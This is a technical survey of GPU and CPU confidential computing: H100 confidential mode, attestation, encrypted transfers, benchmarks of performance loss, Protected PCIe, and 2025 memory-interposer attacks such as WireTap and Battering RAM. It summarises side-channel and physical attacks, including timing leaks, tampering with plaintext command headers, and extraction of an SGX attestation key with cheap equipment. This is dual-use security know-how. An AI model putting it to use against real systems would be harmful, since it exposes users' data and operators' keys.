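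Volos and colleagues could not build the modified GPU, so they emulated its new commands in software on an NVIDIA Titan Black. Training a small image classifier took 53 percent longer, mainly because the emulator spent 3 microseconds decrypting each launch command. They estimated that a hardware engine would need about 30 nanoseconds, which would reduce the added time to 17 percent. A second neural network took 33 percent longer because it did less arithmetic relative to the data it copied. An option-pricing program took 26 percent longer because of encrypted copying and one-time setup. It ran one long GPU function per batch, so decrypting launch commands was not a factor.

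### Telekine: hiding when the GPU works

Encryption hides the data that the CPU and GPU exchange, but not the timing of the exchanges. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) showed that this timing can reveal a user's data to an observer even if the GPU has protections like Graviton's.

In this attack, a hostile operating system measures how long each GPU function takes while ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, processes encrypted pictures. The attacker trains a second model to guess a picture's subject from these times. It guessed correctly 78 percent of the time with two possible subjects and 42 percent with four, compared with 50 and 25 percent for random guessing. When the classifier processed 32 pictures of the same subject together, the four-way score rose to 65 percent. The total running time was of little use to the attacker.

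Hunt and colleagues suspect that the GPU's speed depends on the data, probably because of multiplications by zero. They ran the attack on AMD GPUs, and it appeared much weaker on NVIDIA's in preliminary tests.

Telekine prevents the attack by making the traffic independent of the data. The application runs on the user's computer and sends encrypted commands to the cloud GPU on a fixed schedule. For machine learning, it sends 512 launch commands, each 320 bytes long, every 15 milliseconds and copies 1 megabyte in each direction every 30 milliseconds. If the application has less to send, Telekine adds dummy commands and data. When a GPU function needs data that has not arrived, it waits inside the GPU, where the operator cannot see the delay.

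Over a simulated network with a 10-millisecond round trip, training three image classifiers took 10 to 22 percent longer than on a machine with its own unprotected GPU. ResNet took 19 percent longer, of which 10 points came from controlling the GPU over a network, 5 from encryption and 4 from the fixed schedule. When the simulated round trip was 50 milliseconds, training the three classifiers took 30 to 109 percent longer.

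Small jobs slowed down much more. Classifying one picture with ResNet took 273 milliseconds instead of 20, while a batch of 256 took 1,195 instead of 988, or 21 percent longer. As with Graviton, the main overhead came from communicating with the GPU, and it mattered less when the GPU did more work for each exchange.

Telekine also needed features that no GPU on sale had. Hunt and colleagues assumed a GPU with its own TEE and wanted its performance counters, which record how the hardware is used, turned off.

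### From film protection to the H100

NVIDIA's engineers started from an existing feature for playing films. The company's GPUs could reserve a region of memory for decoded video, and only the display hardware could send data out of it. If any other unit read from the region and then tried to write outside it, the GPU stopped that unit with a fault.

NVIDIA's engineers first adapted this idea to Ampere, the GPU generation before the H100's Hopper, and tested it with Microsoft. The prototype kept data confidential but not code, and it did not protect the integrity of either. The H100 added the missing protections, although the engineers asked for the necessary hardware late in the chip's development. NVIDIA opened the feature to early users in July 2023 and later made it generally available with version 12.4 of CUDA, its software for programming GPUs. With that release, a virtual machine could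 be assigned one confidential GPU.

Unlike Graviton, the H100 trusts its driver. NVIDIA could do this because the driver runs inside a confidential virtual machine, where the operator cannot change it. The GPU therefore does not have to check every change to its address tables. However, Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protections, because the virtual machine has full control of the GPU.

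NVIDIA has published only an outline of the security hardware. Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of the rest from patents, from the open-source parts of the driver and by intercepting messages between the driver and the GPU. They describe four kinds of unit:

- The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor.
- The GPU System Processor manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the driver.
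- SEC2, a security processor, appears to set up the protected memory and sign attestation reports. It also checks signed commands.
- The copy engines move data by DMA and contain AES hardware.

NVIDIA's descriptions differ on whether the Foundation Security Processor or SEC2 handles attestation. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both components are inside the trust boundary.

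### Starting in confidential mode

The H100's root of trust, the part on which every later check depends, is in the chip itself. It consists of the chip's identity key and startup code that nobody can change. The GPU starts in confidential mode as follows:

1. The operator sets a bit in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, then resets the GPU. The reset erases its memory and registers.
2. The startup code checks NVIDIA's signature on the first firmware. Each stage then checks the next before running it.
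3. The firmware turns on the firewall that blocks outside access to protected memory.
4. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a common key over a connection that others can read. They derive separate keys from it for different units, directions and kinds of software.
5. A verifier checks the GPU's certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked them, and compares the GPU's signed measurements with NVIDIA's published values.
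6. The verifier or the user marks the GPU as ready. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the driver refuses all work until then.

Gu and colleagues list 44 keys, 32 of them for the copy engines. The attestation report has room for 64 measurements. NVIDIA measures selected registers and firmware because the GPU has too much changing state to measure all of it. When the virtual machine shuts down, another reset deletes the keys and erases the memory.

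The firewall divides HBM into a large protected region and a small unprotected one. The operator normally reaches a GPU's registers and memory through address ranges on the PCIe connection. In confidential mode, the firewall closes the range that leads to protected memory and hides most of the registers.

To test this, Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's 16-megabyte register range. With protection off, 7.94 percent returned a non-zero value. With protection on, only 1,042 did, or about 0.02 percent. NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that the operator can manage the GPU, but it does not document all of them. Gu and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the 1,042 are harmless, and asked NVIDIA what those registers do.

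The H100 also restricts where its own units can write, much as the film feature did. The units that run a customer's programs cannot write outside protected memory, while copy engines can, but their hardware encrypts whatever they take out of it. A faulty GPU program therefore cannot write the customer's data in plaintext to memory the operator can read.

### One prompt, there and back

Suppose a user sends a 1,000-token prompt to a model whose weights are already in HBM. At 4 bytes per token, the prompt takes up 4 kilobytes. NVIDIA has not published the code for part of this path, so step 4 relies partly on what Gu and colleagues inferred.

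1. The serving program in the confidential virtual machine decrypts the message from the network and converts the text into token numbers. It keeps them in private memory, which the CPU encrypts with the virtual machine's own key.
2. The driver encrypts the token numbers again, this time with AES-GCM and a key that it shares with a copy engine. It writes the ciphertext to the bounce buffer, which is the first copy. The serving program waits while the CPU does this.
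3. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks its authentication tag, decrypts it and writes the plaintext to protected HBM. This is the second copy, and the GPU cannot start on the prompt until it is complete.
4. The driver encrypts or signs the commands that launch the model's functions and puts them in shared memory. The GPU fetches and checks them. If it has no earlier work to do, it sits idle during this step.
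5. The GPU processes the prompt. The weights, the prompt and the KV cache are all in plaintext in HBM, so this step involves no encryption.
6. The copy engine encrypts the first token of the reply with a different key and writes it to the bounce buffer. This is the third copy. The GPU also sends an encrypted signal that the work is complete.
7. The driver copies the ciphertext into private memory, checks it and decrypts it. This is the fourth copy. A simple serving program waits for the token before it starts the next step, because the token might end the reply.
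8. The program repeats steps 4 to 7 for each further token, then encrypts the text and sends it to the user.

Without confidential mode, the GPU can read the prompt directly from the virtual machine's memory and write the reply back, so each direction needs only one copy. Confidential mode requires extra encryption because, as *PipeLLM* (2024) notes, the virtual machine's memory and its traffic with the GPU are encrypted separately. The GPU never receives the key to that memory.

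The CPU's encryption speed limits how fast large transfers can run. NVIDIA first measured about 4 gigabytes per second on the H100. At that rate, 60 gigabytes of weights would take 15 seconds to load. In 2026, Yin and Wang measured 10 gigabytes per second on an H200, a later Hopper GPU, and 55 with protection off. Software accounts for some of the variation. NVIDIA recommends version 3.5 or newer of the OpenSSL encryption library because it uses faster processor instructions.

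For a short prompt, the transfer rate hardly matters. The blog post *GPU Confidential Computing* estimates that an H100 spends as long computing as it does receiving data at 4 gigabytes per second if it performs about 250,000 arithmetic operations per byte received. Running a model with 8 billion weights on a 1,000-token prompt takes about 16 trillion operations, or 4 billion per byte received.

But that estimate leaves out the fixed delay of each crossing. On the H200, Yin and Wang found that copying just 32 bytes from the GPU took 35 microseconds in confidential mode. Issuing the copies from sixteen parallel queues hardly reduced the time per copy. Such delays are more noticeable in programs that communicate with the GPU often, which is one reason later benchmarks of Hopper GPUs disagree.

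Each key for the encrypted connection also has a limited life, because AES-GCM becomes unsafe if a sender uses the same counter value twice with the same key. In *nvTrust*, a collection of tools for the early release, NVIDIA told users to restart the virtual machine when it reached this limit. By 2025, NVIDIA's software replaced the key automatically, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

### What the operator can still see

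Gu and colleagues also examined the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile operator could. They found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU System Processor but leaves the headers in plaintext. Each header includes a sequence number and a length, and the length can reveal the command's type. The command queue also contains plaintext pointers to the next command. An operator might be able to change these to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

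An operator could find these queues fairly easily. The driver keeps a list of their addresses in shared memory, and the first entry is the address of the list itself, so the operator only has to search for a page that begins with its own address.

The timing of transfers also leaks a little information. Among 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer could estimate a transfer's size without reading it. Gu and colleagues recommend making all such requests take the same time or adding random delays.

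Researchers found a different weakness in how the GPU erases memory. The driver signs its erase commands, so an operator can read them but not alter them. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so its report that the erase has finished is unprotected, and an operator could tamper with it.

None of these findings exposed a prompt or a model's weights, and Gu and colleagues reported them all to NVIDIA. The researchers could not fully inspect the closed-source CUDA software that moves customers' data, so they marked its security as unknown.

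### Why HBM stays in plaintext

NVIDIA left HBM unencrypted because it considers memory inside the package "secure against everyday physical attack tools" (quoted in *GPU Confidential Computing*). An attacker can plug a recording device into a PCIe slot or between a memory module and its socket. HBM has no such socket, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach its wires.

Leaving the GPU's memory unencrypted preserves its main advantage for language models, which is memory bandwidth. The H100's HBM delivers about 3.35 terabytes per second, so the GPU can read 60 gigabytes of weights in about 18 milliseconds. During decode, it has to do this for every token, or for every batch of tokens if it serves several users at once.

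SGX's full protection adds counters and check values equal to 27 percent of the data's size, which would leave about 63 of an H100's 80 gigabytes for data. Reading them along with the weights would take about 23 milliseconds instead of 18, before any delay from the checks themselves.

NVIDIA could instead have encrypted HBM without an integrity tree, as Intel and AMD do with main memory. This would use no extra bandwidth, but to match the memory's speed of 3.35 terabytes per second, the encryption hardware would have to process about 209 billion 16-byte blocks every second. If one AES unit can handle 2 billion blocks per second, the GPU would need about 105 of them. They would take up chip area, use power and add a short delay to each read.

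Measurements on a newer GPU suggest that access control adds very little overhead. Yin and Wang ran 96,000 matrix multiplications in a row on a B300 without involving the CPU, and confidential mode added 0.12 percent to the time. In a separate test of HBM access, however, bandwidth fell by 9 percent.

The remaining physical risk depends on what the attacker wants. A physical attack is likely to destroy the chip, which protects a user's prompt fairly well because the prompt may exist in only one GPU and only for a few seconds. A valuable model is less well protected, because an operator may have hundreds of GPUs holding the same weights and could destroy several while trying to extract them. Volos and colleagues also mention that the company assembling the package could hide an extra chip between the GPU and its memory, but they left this attack out of scope.

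Plaintext memory also makes the firewall a single point of failure. An attacker who gets past the H100's firewall, for example through a firmware flaw, would find plaintext, whereas a hypervisor that gets past a CPU's access checks usually finds only ciphertext. HBM has no cryptographic check for altered or replayed data, so its integrity and freshness depend on blocking unauthorized writes.

The H100 protects its HBM with a firewall but does not encrypt it, according to Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, a confidential computing company. Some descriptions get this wrong. Phala's own *How Nvidia Enable Confidential AI*, for example, says that the H100 encrypts its HBM with AES-256-GCM. A customer who relied on that description would expect a defence against physical probing that the chip does not have.

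### Features that confidential mode turns off

The H100 disables its performance counters in confidential mode, as Hunt and colleagues had wanted. Developers use these counters to find out why a program is slow, but an attacker could use them to infer what the program is doing. Confidential mode also disables JTAG, a standard connection for debugging chips. The server's management controller, which technicians use to work on the machine remotely, can read only basic information about the GPU's health.

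Turning off the counters does not stop the kind of attack that Telekine was designed to prevent, because that attack timed GPU functions from the CPU. The H100 encrypts its completion signals, but that does not hide when they arrive. NVIDIA describes no equivalent of Telekine's fixed schedule, which would slow down short tasks. Nobody has shown that the image attack works on a confidential H100, and its weak results on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs suggest that it would be harder there.

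Developers also lose some of their usual tools. The firewall blocks Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's program for recording CPU and GPU activity over time. NVIDIA's development mode, CC-DevTools, keeps the encryption and bounce buffers but turns the performance counters back on. A GPU in this mode fails the normal attestation check, so an operator cannot secretly use it to watch a customer's workload.

Programs also had to change how they time GPU functions. Many AI libraries try several versions of a function and keep the fastest. FlashInfer, a library for running language models, normally compares them using event timers, which record when the GPU reaches marked points in its work. In confidential mode, it instead reads a clock register on the GPU, which NVIDIA says allows accurate comparisons. The customer's own software can therefore still get some timing information from the H100.

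NVIDIA wanted existing programs to run unchanged, and most can, but some memory functions work differently. Programs often use pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place so that the GPU can read it directly. A confidential virtual machine does not allow this direct access, so the driver moves the data through the bounce buffer in encrypted pages, which is slower. A related function, which normally gives the GPU access to a program's existing memory, returns an error.

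Administrators also have to keep the driver loaded when the GPU is idle. If the driver unloads, it loses the session keys, and the GPU cannot establish new ones until a reset has erased its memory. The model's weights then have to be reloaded over the slow encrypted connection.

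## 2024 to 2026: why measured slowdowns on Hopper GPUs differ so widely

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers reported effects of confidential mode on Hopper GPUs ranging from no measurable loss to an 82-fold slowdown. Most of this variation comes from differences in workload. A model that stays in HBM exchanges only a few kilobytes with the CPU for each token, while a program that keeps reloading weights moves gigabytes. Researchers obtained the most extreme figures by emulating encryption that NVIDIA's hardware did not yet offer.

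### Models that stay in GPU memory

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested three language models on one H100 and one H200. They ran vLLM with and without the GPU's protection, using prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They concluded that the protection reduces throughput by less than 7 percent for most typical queries. The table gives their results for one request at a time, with tokens per second converted to time per token.

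| GPU | Model | Time per token, protection off | Time added by protection | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6 ms | 0.56 ms | 6.8% |
| H100 | Phi-3 14B | 14.3 ms | 0.69 ms | 4.6% |
| H100 | Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | 403 ms | none measurable | 0% |
| H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 ms | 0.73 ms | 8.8% |
| H200 | Phi-3 14B | 13.7 ms | 0.91 ms | 6.2% |
| H200 | Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | 240 ms | 5.6 ms | 2.3% |

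The results for the two smaller models roughly fit the overhead model. Phi-3 takes nearly twice as long per token as the 8B model, but protection adds only slightly more time per token than it does for the 8B model, so Phi-3's percentage slowdown is smaller.

Zhu and colleagues also concluded that the overhead approaches zero for large models, but they based this on an unusually slow test. They compressed the 70B model to 4 bits per weight to fit it on one GPU, which leaves about 35 gigabytes of weights. The H100 they used can read that much from HBM in about 9 milliseconds, yet each token took 403 milliseconds. At that speed, an extra 0.7 milliseconds would be indistinguishable from normal variation in the measurements. The model produced about 2.5 tokens per second, well below the 6 that the researchers consider necessary for a smooth experience. A faster version of the same model would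 probably show a larger percentage loss. The 5.6 milliseconds added on the H200 are also inconsistent with a small fixed delay, and the paper does not explain them.

Longer sequences made little difference to the slowdown. On the H100, the 8B model lost 7.2 percent on sequences of up to 100 tokens and 6.7 percent on those above 500. On the H200, Phi-3 lost slightly more on the longer sequences.

The first token slowed more than the rest. Its delay rose by 18 to 26 percent for the two smaller models, although this was only 5 to 11 milliseconds.

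A second group, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), found similar losses in *Confidential LLM Inference*. They rented confidential and ordinary H100 machines from Microsoft's Azure cloud and ran Llama 2 7B on both with vLLM. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 4.4 to 7.5 percent. The loss shrank as they processed more requests together or used longer prompts.

### A busy server

In a July 2026 test, three engineers at Mozilla-owned Anonym measured losses about twice as large (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*). They used a Google Cloud machine with one H100 and sent 10 requests per second to Mistral 7B and 5 per second to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

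The published throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent are relative to throughput with protection on. Relative to unprotected throughput, Mistral lost 15.0 percent, falling from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and Qwen3 lost 17.5 percent, falling from 994 to 820. The published figures give the percentage of extra machines an operator would need to restore the original output.

The average time to first token rose by 22 percent for Mistral and 28 percent for Qwen3. These increases are a poor measure of how fast the GPU processes a prompt, because both servers were badly overloaded. Even without protection, Mistral's first token took about 280 seconds to arrive. The rest of the reply took another 35 seconds at 28.5 tokens per second, so a typical reply had about 1,000 tokens. At 1,459 tokens per second in total, the server could finish only about 1.5 such replies per second, while 10 new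 requests arrived every second. Users would have spent nearly all of those 280 seconds in a queue, which moved more slowly with protection on.

Wang and colleagues also ran a test that kept a fixed number of requests in progress. The results work out to a 10 to 17 percent loss of throughput with protection on. Qwen3 reached its maximum output at 32 simultaneous requests with protection, while its output without protection kept rising until about 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without. A modest loss of capacity can therefore cause a long delay if an operator runs the server close to its limit.

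It is not clear why this server slowed down more than the earlier ones. In the overloaded test, each Mistral token took 4.6 milliseconds longer with protection on, compared with about 0.6 milliseconds for the similarly sized model in Zhu and colleagues' test. A fixed delay per step cannot account for both. The Mistral server was handling about 50 requests at once, so the serving software had more to prepare and copy at each step. Yin and Wang found that these copies block the program, which could explain part of the difference, but Wang and colleagues did not profile the server.

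### Language models on processors alone

A small model can also run in a processor's TEE, without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues tested this on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon servers, using the processors' built-in units for matrix arithmetic. Their baseline was the same machine without virtualization or protection.

With one processor, SGX reduced the performance of Llama 2 7B by 4.8 to 6.2 percent and TDX reduced it by 5.5 to 10.7 percent. Part of TDX's loss comes from the virtual machine it runs in, since a virtual machine without any protection reduced performance by 1.8 to 5.4 percent. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up about 14 gigabytes, roughly 150 times what an application could use in the original SGX. It could run inside an enclave at this speed only because Intel had dropped the integrity tree.

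These losses resemble the H100's but have a different cause. The processor encrypts its main memory, so every weight it reads passes through the encryption engine. When Chrapek and colleagues timed each part of the model under TDX, the operations that moved the most data accounted for most of the added time. Larger batches reduced the loss because the processor did more arithmetic for each weight it read. Longer prompts helped only up to about 2,048 tokens. Beyond that, the KV cache outgrew the processor's own caches and memory traffic rose again.

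The overhead was much higher with two processors than with one. TDX's loss grew to between 12 and 24 percent, and SGX added as much as 230 percent to the running time. Most of SGX's slowdown came from software that treated both processors' memory as one pool, though the hardware also encrypts traffic between the processors. The software could put all the data beside one processor, so the other had to fetch everything over the link. A setting meant to speed up AI by dividing each processor's memory into smaller zones raised the overhead from about 5 percent to 42 percent. Better software could recover much of the lost speed without weakening the protection.

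GPUs were far faster but cost more to rent. At Google's prices, generating a million tokens on a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much as on a TDX processor when the machine served one short request at a time. The costs became equal at about 128 simultaneous requests, or fewer when prompts were longer. A processor TEE therefore makes sense for a small model with light traffic.

### Loading and swapping

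The H100's losses grow quickly when data has to move in bulk. *PipeLLM* includes measurements of how long a program waits after asking an H100 to copy data from the CPU:

| Amount copied | Wait, protection off | Wait, protection on |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | 1.4 microseconds | 15 microseconds |
| 128 kilobytes | 1.2 microseconds | 23 microseconds |
| 1 megabyte | 1.2 microseconds | 163 microseconds |
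| 32 megabytes | 1.4 microseconds | 5,252 microseconds |

Without protection, a program's wait is the same for any transfer size because the copy continues in the background, but with protection the program has to wait while the CPU encrypts the data. The protected wait is roughly 15 microseconds plus 0.16 nanoseconds per byte, so the per-byte part becomes the larger one at about 100 kilobytes. Protection reduced the sustained transfer rate from 55.3 to 5.8 gigabytes per second.

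At those rates, loading a 16-gigabyte model takes 2.8 seconds instead of 0.3. If the model then runs for an hour, the extra 2.5 seconds add less than 0.1 percent to the total time. If it runs for only 10 seconds before another model replaces it, they add about 24 percent.

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) studied a service of the second kind. One H100 ran three models of 16 to 27 gigabytes, loading one at a time. Requests arrived in irregular patterns over 20-minute runs, and the researchers tried several rules for how many requests to collect before switching models.

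Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31 to 41 percent. With a 40-second deadline, the protected machine completed about 50 percent of requests in time, compared with about 70 percent for the unprotected one. With an 80-second deadline, both completed more than 90 percent.

Once a model was in memory, it processed requests at the same rate in either mode, so slower loading caused nearly all of the loss. Even without protection, the GPU spent less than half its time answering requests and most of the rest loading models. An operator can reduce the loss by collecting larger batches before switching models, but users then wait longer. In these tests, the rule that gave the shortest delays had the lowest throughput.

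A single model can cause the same problem if it does not fit in the GPU's memory. PipeLLM tested OPT-66B, which needs 132 gigabytes, on an H100 with 80 gigabytes. The serving program, FlexGen, kept some layers in main memory and copied them to the GPU when it needed them. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 83 to 88 percent. The cost model predicts a similar reduction, about 90 percent, if copying speed limits throughput, because that speed drops from 55.3 to 5.8 gigabytes per second.

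OPT-30B fits on the GPU, but its 60 gigabytes of weights leave little space for the KV cache. When many requests arrived together, vLLM paused some of them and moved their caches to main memory, and confidential computing reduced performance by 33 to 53 percent. At low request rates on the same server, vLLM rarely swapped anything, and confidential computing made almost no difference.

### PipeLLM: encrypting data before the program asks for it

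*PipeLLM* reduces this loss by encrypting data early, while the GPU is still busy with earlier work. The difficulty is that each message must use the next value of a counter that the CPU and GPU both keep. The system therefore has to guess which data the program will ask for and also which counter value will be current at that moment. It works in four steps:

1. It watches earlier copies to find a pattern. Swapped weights and caches usually exceed 128 kilobytes, while ordinary messages are smaller than 8, so it can tell them apart by size. Weights tend to return in the same order on every pass. Caches return either in the order they left or in reverse.
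2. It encrypts the next pieces in advance. Small messages will use up some counter values in the meantime, so it picks slightly higher values than it would otherwise need.
3. It keeps the ciphertext in the virtual machine's private memory and blocks writes to the original data. If the program tries to change that data, the processor raises an exception, and PipeLLM knows that its encrypted copy is out of date.
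4. When the program requests a copy, PipeLLM checks the address, length and counter value. If they match, it moves the finished ciphertext to the bounce buffer.

Many wrong guesses do little harm. Suppose the counter is at 1, and PipeLLM has encrypted blocks A, B and C with the values 1, 2 and 3. The program then asks for C followed by A, as part of one group of copies. PipeLLM holds C back and sends A, which advances the counter to 2. It then sends a one-byte dummy message to advance the counter to 3, and sends C. The order within a group does not matter, because the program waits for the whole group before it starts computing.

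PipeLLM discards its encrypted copy of B and must encrypt B again if the program needs it later. The dummy message used the same counter value as the discarded copy, which would be unsafe if an operator could see both, so unused ciphertext must stay in private memory. If PipeLLM guesses too low a counter value, the counter has already passed it, so PipeLLM discards the prepared data and starts again.

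PipeLLM handles data leaving the GPU similarly, letting the program continue before the CPU has decrypted a swapped-out block. If the program tries to use the block before then, an exception forces the CPU to decrypt it immediately.

With PipeLLM, the loss from keeping weights in main memory fell from as much as 88 percent to less than 20 percent. The loss from swapping OPT-30B's cache fell from 33–53 percent to 5–14 percent. Much of the remaining loss came from the confidential copying path, which reached only about 40 gigabytes per second even when the CPU had encrypted everything beforehand.

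The designers also deliberately made every prediction of the order wrong. Performance dropped by only a further 8.3 percent, because PipeLLM could still use much of the prepared data after sending dummy messages. Most of the gain therefore comes from encrypting in the background, and accurate guesses matter less. Without encrypting in advance, the ordinary system with four encryption threads was slower than PipeLLM with two.

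PipeLLM requires no changes to the AI program, but it uses extra CPU time and leaks some information. An operator who notices the dummy messages can tell that the model is swapping and how often the predictions fail. The designers say the security consequences are unclear. They also considered encrypting unchanging weights once and sending the same ciphertext every time. That would avoid nearly all the encryption work, but it would show an operator which transfers were identical and could allow replay.

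### Slowdowns of up to 82-fold in training

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published slowdown. In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different examples. The GPUs then use an operation called all-reduce to combine their gradients, the weight adjustments each has calculated.

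The GPUs in this study pass pieces of the gradients around a ring. With n GPUs, one all-reduce takes n − 1 steps to add up the pieces and another n − 1 to distribute the totals. At each step, a GPU encrypts and authenticates the piece it sends and does the same work in reverse on the piece it receives. That makes four cryptographic operations per step pair, or, for k all-reduces in each round of training:

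operations = 4 × k × (n − 1)

ResNet-50, a small image classifier, needs 5 all-reduces per round, or 60 operations on four GPUs. GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, needs 142 all-reduces, or 1,704 operations. Without encryption, this communication took at most 2.6 percent of GPT-2-XL's training time because it overlapped with computation.

On four GPUs, a round of training took 8.68 times as long with encryption as without it, on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. The individual results range from 3.29 for ResNet-50 to about 42 for the two GPT-2 models, so their ordinary mean must be at least 16. The reported average could be a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values, but the paper does not say so. On eight GPUs, each all-reduce needs 28 operations, up from 12 on four, and GPT-2-XL took 81.8 times as long with encryption.

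Verma and Drean say the study used emulated drivers, and its methods section confirms that the multi-GPU encryption was emulated. NVIDIA had not released drivers that supported it, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' ordinary computing units. They checked these programs against a single real H100 in confidential mode, and training times came within 16 percent for the image classifiers and about 1.3 percent for the language models. Because the check used only one GPU, it could not test encryption between GPUs.

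A rough calculation suggests that the emulation was much slower than NVIDIA's hardware. GPT-2-XL has about 6 gigabytes of gradients. In a ring of four GPUs, each one encrypts and sends 1.5 times that amount, or 9 gigabytes, and receives and decrypts another 9. An unprotected round took at least 0.2 seconds, so a 41.6-fold slowdown adds at least 8 seconds. The emulated encryption could therefore have handled at most about 2.2 gigabytes per second, while the H100's copy engines decrypted about 40 gigabytes per second in PipeLLM's tests.

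The study is more useful for showing why frequent small exchanges are slow. Lee and colleagues increased the size of each exchange from 44 to 430 megabytes, which cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. Each transfer took 1.6 times as long to encrypt, but total encryption time fell by 90 percent. With this change, GPT-2-XL took 3.03 times as long on four GPUs as it did without protection, and 1.62 times as long on two. Larger exchanges should also help on real hardware, though the size of the gain would differ.

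The blog post *GPU Confidential Computing* presents the 41-fold figure as a hardware result, but the figure is not a sound basis for planning a real system. Verma and Drean measured an 18 to 32 percent loss in training speed on eight real H200s with unencrypted NVLink traffic.

The table puts the GPU results on one scale.

| Study | What crosses the protected boundary | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|
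| Zhu and colleagues | Commands and tokens, one request at a time | 0–9% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Commands and tokens, various batch sizes | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Commands and tokens on an overloaded server | 15–18% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Whole models, repeatedly | 31–41% |
| *PipeLLM*, before its improvements | Layers of a model too large for the GPU | 83–88% |
| Lee and colleagues, emulated | Gradients between four GPUs | 88% on average, 98% at worst |

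### Protected PCIe: eight GPUs for one tenant

Large models need several GPUs that can exchange data quickly, which Hopper's original confidential mode did not allow. That mode treated NVLink and the NVSwitches as untrusted, so a GPU's copy engine would have had to encrypt everything it sent to another GPU. NVIDIA says this extra step adds delay and can slow some workloads. Its alternative, Protected PCIe, treats NVLink as trusted and sends the data over it in plaintext. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs still passes through encrypted bounce buffers.

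Protected PCIe works only on air-cooled servers with eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches, and one confidential virtual machine receives all of them. On each server, either every GPU uses the original mode, with one GPU per virtual machine, or the whole group uses Protected PCIe. According to NVIDIA's release notes, GPUs can exchange data directly only over NVLink, and programs must use NCCL, the company's communication library.

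NVIDIA announced the general release with version 12.8 of CUDA and said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance, but gave no measurements. The alternatives were slow. Chrapek and colleagues note that confidential H100 machines in the cloud had to send data to each other through their CPUs, at about 3 gigabytes per second instead of 40. At that rate, sending one copy of the gradients of a model with 7 billion weights, about 14 gigabytes, would take nearly 5 seconds. With NVLink unencrypted, Verma and Drean found that large transfers between H200s kept 94 percent of their normal bandwidth, although each exchange still took 9 to 13 microseconds longer.

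In return, the tenant must trust the wiring between the GPUs and the switches that route the data. This wiring carries partial results computed from users' prompts and, in training that divides a model among GPUs, the weights. Someone who tapped NVLink could read all of this without breaking any encryption. The data also has no authentication tags, so the GPUs could not detect a change cryptographically.

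In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a respondent confirmed that a physical attack could expose this data and called the design "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". The respondent listed three obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so decoding equipment may be hard to obtain. An attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board. This might also disturb the signal enough for the user to notice errors or a slowdown. How much these obstacles hinder an attack depends on the attacker's resources, and an operator who owns the server can work on it undisturbed.

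Protection against software attacks depends on two other measures: no other tenant shares the switches, and attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the verifier checks that every GPU is in the right mode, that the switches are configured correctly, and that the connections between them match the expected layout. A tenant who skips checking the switches could be sending plaintext through a switch that the operator has reconfigured.

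Giving one tenant the whole group can also waste hardware, as Yin and Wang point out. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each needs 140 gigabytes, which fits on two 80-gigabyte H100s with a little room for the KV cache. Under Protected PCIe, its owner has to rent eight. The owner could run four copies of the model, but the extra GPUs are worth renting only if traffic keeps all four copies busy.

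## 2025: inexpensive physical attacks on encrypted server memory

When Intel and AMD left out the integrity tree, they accepted that someone with access to a server's memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory modules, could watch encrypted data or put old data back. The price of the equipment seemed to keep most people from trying. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put a setup for recording memory traffic at about $170,000. In September and October 2025, two teams of researchers disclosed three attacks using equipment that cost less than €50 in one case and less than $1,000 in the other two.

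All three attacks use an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM interposer. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and then TEE.fail, which extends the attack to newer memory.

### What each attack exploited

WireTap only records traffic. Because AES-XTS encryption is deterministic, an observer can build what Intel (2025) calls a dictionary for translating ciphertext into plaintext, provided the data can take only a few values. The dictionary would not contain a long random value that appears only once, but cryptographic code handles many small intermediate values that depend on its secret key, and recognizing enough of them reveals the key.

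The team used this to extract an SGX attestation key. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost of the equipment, built with second-hand electronics, at less than $1,000. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the extraction took less than 45 minutes. The researchers used a forged report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its data private, and received the secret seed that the network shares among its trusted machines.

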